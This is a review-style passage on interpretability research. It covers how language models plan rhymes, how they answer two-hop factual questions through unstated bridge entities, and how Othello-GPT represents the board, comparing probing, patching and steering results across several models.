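Ma and Rui first used probes to look for rhyme planning. They collected 1,200 couplets, with first lines by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and second lines by the model under study, and trained probes to predict the rhyme word from the model's activity at different tokens. If the model builds up information about the rhyme gradually, a probe at the first token of the second line should do better than one at the newline, because it is closer to the rhyme. But in the largest model of each family, the newline probe did clearly better. The largest gap was 0.38, in Gemma-3-27B. The rhyme word came about eight tokens after the newline on average, and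 in ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

The newline comes right after the rhyme word, so attention may still just copy the sound there without any later step using it. To test this, Ma and Rui patched the rhyme word and the newline separately, using five pairs of prompts and 20 samples of each. The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they replaced the activity in all layers at one token.

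| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the newline. The probes also found it there in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but replacing it almost never changed the rhyme. Those two models still used the last word of the first line.

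Patching one layer at a time showed where Gemma-3-27B switches from relying on the last word to relying on the newline. In the early layers, patching the last word was very effective and patching the newline did nothing. Around layer 30 of 62, the last word lost most of its influence and the newline gained it, a switch Ma and Rui call a *handoff*. The effect at the newline peaked at 63% in layer 33. By then the model had already copied the rhyme sound to the newline, so changing the last word had little effect. All five pairs of prompts showed the newline effect, but it ranged from 40% to 90%, so the 63% is a rough figure.

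They traced the handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Replacing the outputs of one, two or three of these heads at the newline had almost no effect, while replacing all five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time. In a stricter version, they changed only the last word, recorded the five heads' outputs at the newline, and inserted only those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the newline in the best layer. Replacing the outputs of randomly chosen heads had no effect.

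Maar and colleagues had already found much the same pattern by steering. Many of their models responded a little to steering at the newline, but the effect was pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui didn't test any Gemma 2 models, so the two studies agree about where this happens, despite using different tools. Maar and colleagues also found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words that rhyme with "night". It was active on the newline after the first line of a couplet but not after the second, when no rhyme was due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B wasn't active on newlines.

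Even Gemma 3 27B may not need the newline to rhyme. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the newline, the model could still rhyme and write lines that led up to the rhyme, though it did best with no blocking. It failed only when they also blocked attention to the last word. The model therefore seems to have two sources for the rhyme, the newline and the last word, and can use the last word when the newline is blocked. Ma and Rui say that further experiments are needed to show that the model uses the newline in normal writing, and not only when researchers have put something unusual there.

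Jacopin tested for rhyme planning at the newline in much smaller models, between 0.6B and 2.6B. In one experiment, Jacopin gave Gemma 2 2B a prompt that ended at a newline, leaving it a whole line to write, and injected a feature for the word "around" at that newline. The model opened its line with "around" in 703 of 720 samples. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about", as the poem required. The injection strongly affected the next word, but its effect did not last until the rhyme.

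Among lines that did not contain the injected word, "around", the number ending in the injected rhyme family fell from 17 to zero. The count for all lines rose from 21 to 38, but this increase is misleading because many of those lines contained "around". Any steering experiment could make this mistake if it counts the injected word itself as a success.

Jacopin then ran a test that needs no transcoder, patching the newline's entire state, in every layer, between poems that differed only in their rhyme word. The rhyme changed to the other poem's in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The newline's activity did differ slightly between the poems, so Gemma 2 2B apparently keeps a trace of the last word there but doesn't use it for the rhyme.

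This result rules out a large effect but not a tiny one, since the design could only detect a rate of about 1.4% or more. It also covers only one model. Llama 3.2 1B rhymed so rarely on these poems that there would have been few rhymes to redirect. Jacopin describes the newline plan as "not recovered" rather than "refuted", partly because the models are much smaller than Haiku. Jacopin also calls the conclusion that they improvise an inference from absence. The patching experiment changed only the newline, so a model that takes its rhyme from the last word, as nearly all of Ma and Rui's models do, would give the same result.

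### How much scale matters

Larger models generally do better on all these tests. When Ma and Rui patched the last word in Qwen3, the new rhyme appeared 1% of the time at 0.6B, 42% at 4B and 76% at 32B. This is partly because larger models are better at rhyming, and the tests can't show planning in a model that can't rhyme.

Maar and colleagues found that models that rhymed better also tended to score higher on their measures of planning. In cases where the models rhymed reliably, small and large models differed much less in how early in the line the rhyme began to affect their output than they did on the other measures. So larger models may prepare for a rhyme more effectively without starting much sooner.

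The a/an task separates planning from general ability more clearly. The smaller Qwen3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's study could usually produce the right noun or number but still output the wrong word before it. The 4B and 8B models had some of the right features, and strengthening those features corrected many answers. Planning seems to develop gradually from parts the models already have.

Size alone doesn't predict whether a model uses the newline. Gemma 2 9B responds to newline steering, but patching the newline has no effect in Gemma-3-12B and almost none in Llama-3.1-70B. Tokenization might contribute, because Gemma gives the line break its own token, whereas Qwen and Llama merge it with the preceding comma. But it can't be the whole reason, since the smaller Gemma 3 models split the text the same way as Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui leave open what makes Gemma-3-27B different.

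Comparisons between models also depend on the tools. Maar and colleagues used the same multiplier for every model, but Jacopin found that the vectors vary greatly in length, from about 4 in Llama 3.2 1B to about 116 in Gemma 2 2B. The same multiplier can therefore steer one model weakly and another strongly. In Jacopin's own results, the strength of the steering effects varied by more than six orders of magnitude and depended more on the transcoder than on the model.

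Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why planning might come late. During training, a model predicts each word of an existing text. If it fails to predict "an", the text still continues with "an", so the model's poor planning doesn't make "accountant" harder to predict. Training that makes a model continue from its own mistakes might encourage planning more. Maar and colleagues found stronger planning in models further trained to follow instructions, which would fit this explanation, but neither team tested it directly.

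### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the conflict is over what counts as planning. Maar and colleagues define it in nearly the same terms as Hanna and Ameisen, with a forward part and a backward part, but accept weaker evidence for each. They count a rhyme sound stored at the end of the first line as the forward part, and any tendency of the next line to favour that sound as the backward part. All 23 models meet that standard. If a plan has to be a particular word that the model chose before starting the line, the open models provide much less evidence. The closest is the effect on "light" and "night", which was moderate in Gemma 3 27B and weak in Gemma 2 9B.

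Most of the remaining disagreement comes from which token each study tested. Maar and colleagues' claim that rhyme planning is universal depends on steering at the last word, while Jacopin's negative result comes from the newline. Where the studies tested the same thing, their results mostly agree. Ma and Rui found no use of the newline in any model below 27B, which is consistent with Jacopin's negative result in a 2.6B model.

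Jacopin may also have used the wrong kind of features to find a plan. Jacopin couldn't compute attribution graphs for these transcoders and instead searched each one for features that directly promote rhyme words. Such features tend to act on the next token, so it isn't surprising that "around" appeared immediately. The patching experiment avoids this problem, so it is the stronger of Jacopin's two results.

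One disagreement remains over how far ordinary models prepare their lines. Maar and colleagues found backward planning in every model, including Qwen3, but Hanna and Ameisen found little of it in Qwen3. A difference between their tests could explain this. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a slight tendency towards the rhyme in the second line would be detectable. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering. This gave the model a much stronger source for the rhyme, which could hide a slight tendency. If so, Qwen3 probably prepares only the last few words of a line, as its look-back circuit would suggest. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same couplets.

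None of these models has been found to do all that Haiku does, with a particular word active at the newline and a line that changes to lead to that word. Gemma-3-27B comes closest, because it moves rhyme information to the newline and uses it from there, but that information may be only the sound of the previous line.

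## Answering two-step questions through an unstated intermediate fact

Two-step factual questions are easier to study than rhyme planning, where researchers don't know in advance which word a model will plan, or whether it will plan one. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would probably think of Texas and then of its capital, Austin. If a language model does the same, a representation of Texas should be active inside it, and replacing that representation with another state's should change the answer to that state's capital.

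Each step is a *hop*, and the unstated middle item is the *bridge entity*. Most current models can write the bridge entity down before they answer, an example of *chain-of-thought* reasoning. Cases where the model answers immediately are more revealing, because any first step then has to happen inside the network.

A correct answer doesn't show that the model took two steps. Dallas and Austin often appear in the same texts, so a model could learn to go directly from one to the other without representing Texas. Researchers call this a *shortcut*.

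### From Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They then computed an attribution graph for the answer and grouped features with related meanings.

The graph has two branches. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. In the other, features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which makes the model more likely to name a capital city. The two branches meet at a group of "say Austin" features. The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin that doesn't go through Texas.

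To test the graph, the researchers inhibited one group of features at a time in Haiku itself, setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not Texas. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features led Haiku to complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

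Haiku therefore seems to work out the place and the kind of answer separately. If it had memorised the whole sentence, it would be unlikely to keep naming state capitals after losing the information about Dallas. But these tests don't show that the answer depends on Texas, because inhibiting Dallas disrupts both the shortcut and the two-step path.

Swapping the intermediate state is a better test. Lindsey and colleagues repeated the analysis with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with California features leading to "Sacramento". When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas and gave no reason to choose Sacramento, so the second step must have used the state the researchers supplied.

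Lindsey and colleagues also swapped in places that aren't US states. These swaps changed the answer too, but they had to inject the new features more strongly. They suggest that such places fit less naturally into the circuit for this prompt. Perhaps Haiku's second step is partly specialised for states, rather than a general procedure for finding any place's capital. Or the word "state" in the prompt may have worked against the new features.

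The swap doesn't measure how much of the answer normally depends on the intermediate step through Texas. A strong enough injection of California could override a shortcut that usually contributes much of the answer. Still, the evidence of a humanlike mechanism is good for this prompt. Haiku represents the same intermediate fact that a person would use and, at a coarse level of detail, takes the same two steps in the same order.

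### Earlier evidence for the bridge

Researchers had looked for bridge entities inside open models for some time before the Haiku study. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes two influential papers from 2024. In the first, Sohee Yang and colleagues found that Llama 2 models reliably recalled the bridge entity but often failed to use it for the second step.

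The second, *Hopping Too Late* by Eden Biran and colleagues, offered a reason. They used *Patchscopes*, a method that gets a model to describe its internal activity. Researchers write a prompt containing a few short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and end it with a placeholder. They take a vector from the run they want to study, insert it at the placeholder, and let the model continue. If the model describes Texas, the vector probably contained information about Texas.

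Biran and colleagues found that early layers identify the bridge and later layers use it to complete the answer. In many failures, the model identified the bridge too late. Layers run in sequence, so if the model identifies Texas only after the layers that could supply its capital have run, it can't go back to them. A person who is slow to think of Texas can still recall its capital.

To test this explanation, the researchers used *back-patching*. They took the vector from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one, and reran the layers in between. This corrected some of the wrong answers, which suggests that those models had both facts and a way of combining them, but too few layers left to do so. It doesn't prove that the bridge alone caused the corrections, since the vector also contains everything else the model has computed at that token.

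Small models often fail in this way. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains, such as the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. The models answered nearly all the single-hop questions correctly but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions in their first phrasing, a shortfall called the *compositionality gap*. They typically erred by giving the bridge, or intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

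A model that answers "Denmark" has probably completed the first hop but not the second. Pan and colleagues describe a related finding by Yu and others, who traced some two-hop errors to high-layer features that promoted the bridge so strongly that it outweighed the correct answer. These errors suggest that the model does use the intermediate fact, because it isn't obvious why a model that relied only on a shortcut from Hamlet to Copenhagen would answer "Denmark".

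### Moving a country from one puzzle to another

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) found stronger evidence in Gemma-2-27B, using puzzles that don't state the question. In "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,", the model has to infer from the examples that each city is paired with its country's capital. The answer is Ottawa, and the unstated intermediate fact is that Oshawa is in Canada. Other puzzles started from universities or landmarks, or had the country's calling code as the answer.

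The researchers used activation patching on pairs of puzzles with different kinds of answers. In one pair, the first puzzle was "Shenzhen, 86. Nantes, 33. Oshawa,", whose answer is Canada's calling code, and the second was "Lausanne, Bern. Okinawa, Tokyo. Florence,", whose answer is Italy's capital. When they copied the output of a few attention heads at the last token of the first puzzle into the second, the model gave substantial probability to "Ottawa", Canada's capital.

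The patched heads seem to have carried "Canada", which the rest of the model, still processing the second puzzle, converted into a capital, Ottawa. Ottawa isn't the answer to either puzzle, and if the heads had carried the first puzzle's answer, patching them should have promoted a calling code. This result rules out the objection that patching only copies a finished answer from one prompt to another.

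A single pair of heads had much of this effect. The researchers patched the pair's output from puzzles linking universities to calling codes into puzzles linking cities to capitals. The capital of the university's country then rose into the model's top ten predictions at least 73% of the time, and became the top prediction more than 40% of the time. Without patching, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The output of these heads was similar for puzzles with the same bridge, regardless of the kind of place the puzzle started from or what it asked for. A second set of heads, in deeper layers, then produced the specific answer.

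The mechanism depended on both the prompt and the model. Gemma-2-27B needed up to 20 examples to reach high accuracy, and the heads that identify the country had more influence when the prompt included more examples. The 2B version was much less accurate and had a weaker, noisier form of the same circuit. So it seems a model can have parts of the step-by-step method without using them reliably.

### Excluding shortcuts

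Many two-hop questions are poor tests of two-step reasoning because a model may go straight from the first item to the answer without using the intermediate fact. Asking the two single-hop questions separately doesn't rule this out, since a model may have both facts and still use the shortcut.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, a later paper by Yang and colleagues, introduced a dataset called SOCRATES to deal with this problem. They chose the relations carefully and excluded questions whose first item and answer might have appeared together in training text. They also removed questions that models could answer by guessing a common answer or matching part of a name.

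Accuracy on the remaining questions varied with the type of bridge. The best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year, as in a question about who won a prize in the year a particular singer was born.

The result for countries is strong evidence that models can combine facts without a shortcut, but their ability is much more specialised than a person's. Someone who knew when the singer was born and who won the prize that year could combine those facts in the same way as facts about a country. A likely reason for the difference is that models get much more training in retrieving facts from a country than from a year, because texts contain many statements about a country's capital, currency, language and so on, and fewer that start from a year.

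This also affects what we can conclude from the circuit studies, whose clearest examples, in Haiku and Gemma, use a US state or a country as the bridge. Researchers naturally choose questions that models answer well, but models may be most humanlike on those questions.

Looking inside a model can help show whether it combined two facts or took a shortcut. Pan and colleagues report that Yang and others used Patchscopes to compare ordinary questions with ones prone to shortcuts. The model usually formed a representation of the intermediate fact when it combined two facts, and skipped this step when it took a shortcut. Removing the shortcuts cut performance by a factor of nearly three, so some of the apparent skill on earlier tests was simple association.

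### Facts learned in separate documents

It's hard to be sure that two real items never appeared together in a model's training data. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by inventing facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o (trained the finished models a little further) on these facts, then asked two-hop questions about them. No text could link the first item to the answer, so any score above chance would be evidence that the model had combined the facts itself.

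The models could answer two-step questions with chain-of-thought reasoning, but without it they failed completely when the two facts came from separate training documents. For example, if one document named an invented person's spouse and another gave the spouse's birthplace, the model could state each fact when asked but couldn't directly answer where the person's spouse was born.

The current version of the paper, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), reports two attempts to fix this. The researchers forced the models to store first-hop facts in earlier layers than second-hop facts, and encouraged the models to carry out the first hop. Neither helped. But the models succeeded when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine two separately learned facts if one was invented and the other was a fact they had learned during their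 original training.

The failure on invented facts doesn't contradict the evidence that Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step in the Dallas example. Haiku learned about Dallas and Texas from a huge variety of texts during its original training, whereas a fact learned from brief fine-tuning may be available in fewer contexts. The failure does show that knowing two facts and being able to combine facts of that kind isn't always enough for a model to combine those two, though it usually is for a person.

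Experiments that train models from scratch suggest the same. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which a transformer learned a large set of single facts and the answers to two-hop questions about some of them. After long training, it could answer new two-hop questions, but only about entities that had already appeared in such questions. The paper's own models also became inaccurate at the second hop when the entities were unfamiliar. A model may therefore need training on a fact both by itself and as the second step of a chain.

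*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) suggests that, after a fact is edited, the second hop fails more often when the vector for the bridge still resembles the old entity. The researchers edited facts in three models so that the first hop led to a new bridge, then asked two-hop questions. They measured whether the vector for the bridge looked more like the new entity or the old one across the layers where the second hop takes place. With editing methods that didn't directly optimise the bridge, the models correctly answered 36% to 45% of questions when the vector looked more like the new entity in most of these layers, and 14% to 24% otherwise.

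The pattern also held across editing methods. Methods that made the bridge look like the new entity in more layers produced more correct answers, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.95 depending on the model. When the researchers raised a setting in their own method to strengthen this effect, the share of layers in which the bridge matched the new entity rose from 67% to 84%, and the share of questions the model answered rose from 51% to 71%. The model combined facts written in this way more often than facts it had learned in its original training.

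This supports the idea that the second hop uses the bridge. It also suggests why models so often fail to combine facts they can state. A model can answer with the right name without representing it in the layers and form that the second hop needs.

### When the answer appears before the bridge

If a model answers a question one hop at a time, each intermediate fact should appear in an earlier layer than whatever depends on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this the *hop-aligned circuit hypothesis* in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They note that most of the evidence for it comes from two-hop questions, often written to a fixed template, and they test it on questions with up to four hops.

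The researchers tested GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, and Llama3-8B on questions from MQuAKE, a dataset that lists the intermediate facts for each question. They kept the questions for which a model answered both the full question and each individual hop correctly. They then used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each bridge could be read from the model's activity at the last token of the question's subject, and the earliest layer at which the final answer could be read at the last token of the question.

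The table gives the average earliest layer for each item, before any filtering of the results.

| Model | Hops | Bridges, in order | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama3-8B | 3 | 4.08, 7.41 | 4.64 |
| Llama3-8B | 4 | 5.61, 5.59, 4.06 | 4.24 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 3.60, 5.24 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 5.37, 3.59, 8.18 | 9.47 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge appears well before the answer in both models, as the hop-aligned hypothesis predicts. On three-hop questions, the answer appears before the second bridge, although the difference in GPT-J is tiny. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer appears before even the first bridge. Liu and colleagues call this *layer-order inversion*. It's a problem for the hypothesis because a layer can't use a result that only a later layer produces.

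The averages for GPT-J on four-hop questions don't show the inversion, since the answer comes after all three bridges. These averages are rough because there were only 42 such questions. But Liu and colleagues report that, when counted question by question, inversion becomes more common as the number of hops increases.

They explain the inversion with a *recall-and-extract* account. In the early layers, the MLPs recall a wide range of information related to the words so far, including information for later hops. This happens at many tokens at once, so the end of the question can activate the final answer before the model has worked out every intermediate fact. In the deeper layers, attention gathers the information that fits the question and extracts the answer. For example, in a question about Dallas, the words "capital", "state" and "Dallas" might together make "Austin" more active before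 "Texas" is fully available.

On this account, a step-by-step circuit is the most probable of several routes to the answer. A shortcut occurs when early recall of the answer decides the outcome without the intermediate facts. Liu and colleagues compare this early recall to human intuition. People show this kind of indirect association in *mediated priming*, where one word makes another easier to recognise through an unstated word that links them. When a model fails, either the early layers haven't recalled enough about the later hops or the deeper layers haven't extracted the answer.

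### Does the early answer affect the output?

The inversion depends on reading vectors from very early layers, where Patchscopes is least reliable. Such a vector contains little information about the rest of the question, so the model may fill in the placeholder with a plausible guess that is sometimes the right name by chance. Looking for the earliest layer where the right name appears makes this worse, because one lucky guess in an early layer is enough to count.

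Liu and colleagues acknowledge the noise and used two filters based on sentence similarity to remove doubtful results. The four-hop inversion in Llama 3 remained, with the answer still appearing before the first bridge. But after filtering, items from later hops tended to appear in deeper layers at the subject token, which is closer to what the hop-aligned hypothesis predicts. So noise probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but it may well exaggerate it.

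The researchers also tested whether the early activity matters for the answer. They ran a model normally, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject of the question. They replaced the activity at one token $i$ and layer $l$ of the normal run with the noisy version, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell:

$$IE(i,l) = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{patch}}^{(i,l)}$$

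In GPT-J, changing the early layers at the last few tokens had a larger effect than changing them at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, changing the early layers at the last few tokens had a much weaker effect than changing the subject token.

The two kinds of evidence come from different models, which is a problem for the account. The inversion is clearest in Llama 3, where early activity at the end of the question has little effect. That activity matters more in GPT-J, where the four-hop averages show no inversion. Even in GPT-J, the test replaces everything at a token that depends on the subject, so it can't show that the early *answer* is responsible. A more specific test would insert a different answer in those early layers and check whether the model gave that answer, much as Lindsey and colleagues inserted California as the bridge.

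The recall-and-extract account is therefore a reasonable hypothesis with incomplete causal support. It fits Haiku's mixture of a two-step path and a shortcut quite well. The inversion is a reason to doubt that models answer longer questions by adding more steps of the same kind. It isn't evidence against the Dallas circuit, since it didn't appear on two-hop questions.

### Accuracy without written reasoning in 2026

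Most of the models in these experiments are small or old, so newer ones may do much better. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models with their written reasoning switched off. They built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, and removed any chain with a direct Wikidata link between two items that weren't next to each other in the chain. This excludes many shortcuts but not all, because two items can appear together in ordinary text without being linked in Wikidata.

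The researchers reported detailed results for the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models. They used a chain only if the model could answer each of its single-hop questions. The models correctly answered between 37% and 64% of two-hop questions, and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops.

The models did far better when the facts were stated in the prompt, which used invented names and included 16 decoy chains. They answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of three-hop questions. Kimi answered 81% of four-hop questions correctly, but only 29% of six-hop questions. This matches the finding by Balesni and colleagues that models can combine two new facts if both are in the prompt. Attention can find a fact in the prompt by matching the name of the bridge, but when the fact is stored in the weights, the model has to produce the bridge early enough for later layers to retrieve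 that fact.

Even when the prompt contained all the information they needed, the models did poorly on some two-step tasks. Given a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of connections, they could almost always name a neighbour of a starting point, but could name a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time.

The Wikidata results also raise a doubt about layer-order inversion. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, Llama3-8B answered 275 (41%) of the 672 four-hop questions for which it could answer each hop on its own. This is surprising for a small model from 2024, since newer and larger models answered no more than 12% of the Wikidata questions. The two datasets differ in several ways, but one possible explanation is that MQuAKE questions are easier to answer by shortcuts or guessing. If so, the early answers that Liu and colleagues found may be typical of questions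 that models can answer without combining all the facts.

The strongest closed models have improved rapidly. One test is *N-hop lookup*, which requires a model to follow a chain of N lookups without writing anything down. When *Think Fast* (2026) introduced the task in June, the best models were reliable on chains of up to five or six lookups. A September follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 63% on the whole task, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100%, including on chains of ten.

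Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on questions that depend on real-world facts. One asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra was always right and Sol was right 30% of the time. Subramani then made the question longer by describing Belgrade indirectly.

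| How the question identifies Belgrade | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The test was informal, with 24 prompts and 20 to 50 attempts at each, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. The count of hidden reasoning tokens shown in OpenAI's interface was zero for both models, so they had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

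A shortcut is unlikely here, because hardly any text would connect Einstein's birthplace with a chemical element. Guessing is more of a concern. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, which leaves only a handful of likely elements, so 20% on the longest version is weak evidence that Astra completed the whole chain. The higher scores are much harder to explain by guessing. Accuracy also falls steadily as the question gets longer, as one would expect if Astra could fail at each added step. Still, Subramani notes that Astra may sometimes reach the answer without taking every step, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which steps it took.

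Astra's architecture may also differ from the others'. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a report in the technology publication The Information that Astra uses *recurrent depth*, running some of its layers more than once before producing a token. OpenAI's researchers accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said they had limited how far Astra uses this design. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, just as adding ordinary layers would.

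Reusing layers could particularly help with two-step questions. Subramani suggests that it gives a model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. Back-patching worked similarly, by returning a late vector to an earlier layer so that the model could run the second hop again. If Biran and colleagues were right that many failures happen because the bridge appears too late, a looped model could avoid those failures without researchers moving any vectors.

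Looping alone isn't always enough. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* cites a small model that reused its layers and could answer two-hop questions about unfamiliar entities, but it had trained on 12.6 two-hop facts for each individual fact. The paper's own looped models trained on only two or four two-hop sentences per fact, and they failed on unfamiliar entities. Astra's improvement could therefore come as much from its training data as from its architecture, and experiments that measure only its answers can't separate the two effects.

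## Board positions inside models trained on game moves

The question about Dallas has one unstated intermediate item, Texas. Following a board game involves far more of them, because a player has to keep track of every square. A short program can work out the true position after any list of moves, so researchers know exactly what a model should represent if it follows the game.

A model trained only on lists of moves is never shown the board. It could learn which moves tend to follow which others, or it could track the position and work out the legal moves from that. A model that tracks the position has a *world model*, an internal representation of the state of whatever the data describe, which it updates and uses to make predictions. Most of the evidence comes from the game Othello.

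### Othello-GPT

Othello is played on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Black and White take turns adding a disc. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour.

Whether a move is legal therefore depends on who owns the discs around it, sometimes all the way across the board. Discs never leave the board, so the list of moves shows which squares are full. But it doesn't show who owns each disc, because one move can flip discs in several directions and a disc may flip many times in a game.

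In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small eight-layer transformer, to continue lists of Othello moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, so a full game was a sequence of 60 tokens. The training data didn't include the rules or even the grid layout of the squares. The researchers trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on games from a collection of about 140,000 championship matches.

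The model trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another version without the games that open with a disc on C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This version still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. It can't have memorised games it hadn't seen, although different openings can lead to some of the same positions.

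### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate above 20% in every layer. Probes with one hidden layer did much better. In the seventh layer of the model trained on random games, they misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for the same layer of an untrained network.

The untrained network preserves some information about the moves, so a probe that could work out the board by itself would have succeeded on that network too. The error rate for the championship model was in between, at 9.4% in its best layer.

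To test whether the model uses this board, the researchers changed one square of it. They took the activity $x$ at the latest move and adjusted it in small steps until the probe reported the board they wanted, $B'$:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's prediction of the board, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that prediction is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. The method is the same as training a probe, except that it changes the activity and leaves the probe fixed. The researchers had to repeat the edit in every layer from a chosen one onwards, because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board.

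The researchers took as many of the model's most likely moves as there were legal moves on the edited board (ten moves if ten were legal). They then counted the illegal moves in that list and the legal moves missing from it as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it, both measured against the edited board. Each illegal move in the list takes the place of a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means that 0.12 errors is about one misplaced move in every 17 positions.

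Li and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 boards that can't arise in a legal game. With the edit, the model averaged even fewer errors, 0.06 compared with 2.59 without it. This is strong evidence that the model uses its internal board, because its training data included no moves from these positions and it couldn't have been repeating what usually comes next.

The researchers also used the editing method to find which squares matter for a particular move. They changed each square in turn and measured how far the probability of the move fell. In the model trained on random games, the important squares were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense because strong players look at the whole position to choose between legal moves.

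### Mine and theirs

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the model represents the board linearly, with each disc encoded as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Li and colleagues had concluded that the representation was essentially nonlinear because their linear probes, which were trained to classify discs as black or white, failed.

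Two moves show the difference. Black opens on C5, which flips the disc on D5 from white to black. White replies on C6, which flips it back to white.

| Square | After Black's C5, with White to move | After White's C6, with Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| C5 | black, theirs | black, mine |
| D5 | black, theirs | white, theirs |
| E4 | white, mine | white, theirs |

The black disc on C5 stays black during White's move, but its code changes from "theirs" to "mine" because it is now Black's turn. The disc on D5 flips from black to white, so its code is still "theirs".

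To see why a linear probe can't read the colours, let $m$ be $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "theirs", and let $p$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. The colour, with $+1$ for black, is then

$$c = p \times m$$

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the model's activations, and no weighted sum of $p$ and $m$ equals their product. A direction that means "black" on Black's turns means "white" on White's turns, so the two cancel out over a whole game. A probe with a hidden layer can use whose turn it is to reverse its reading when necessary.

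Linear probes trained to label each square black, white or empty got at most about 75% of squares right. A probe would score about the same if it recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others, since about 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. When Nanda and colleagues changed the labels to "mine", "theirs" and "empty", linear probes got 99.6% of squares right on the same model.

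The model's labels, "mine" and "theirs", suit the task better than black and white because the rules are the same for both players. A model that uses them can learn each rule once and apply it on every turn, instead of learning a separate version for each color. Black and white may seem more natural to people, and Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers can easily project their own preconceptions onto a model when they choose what to probe for.

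The new encoding also made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a square by adding one vector to the residual stream in each layer, in the direction the probe had learned for "mine" or "theirs". The model then made 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which gave 0.02 errors.

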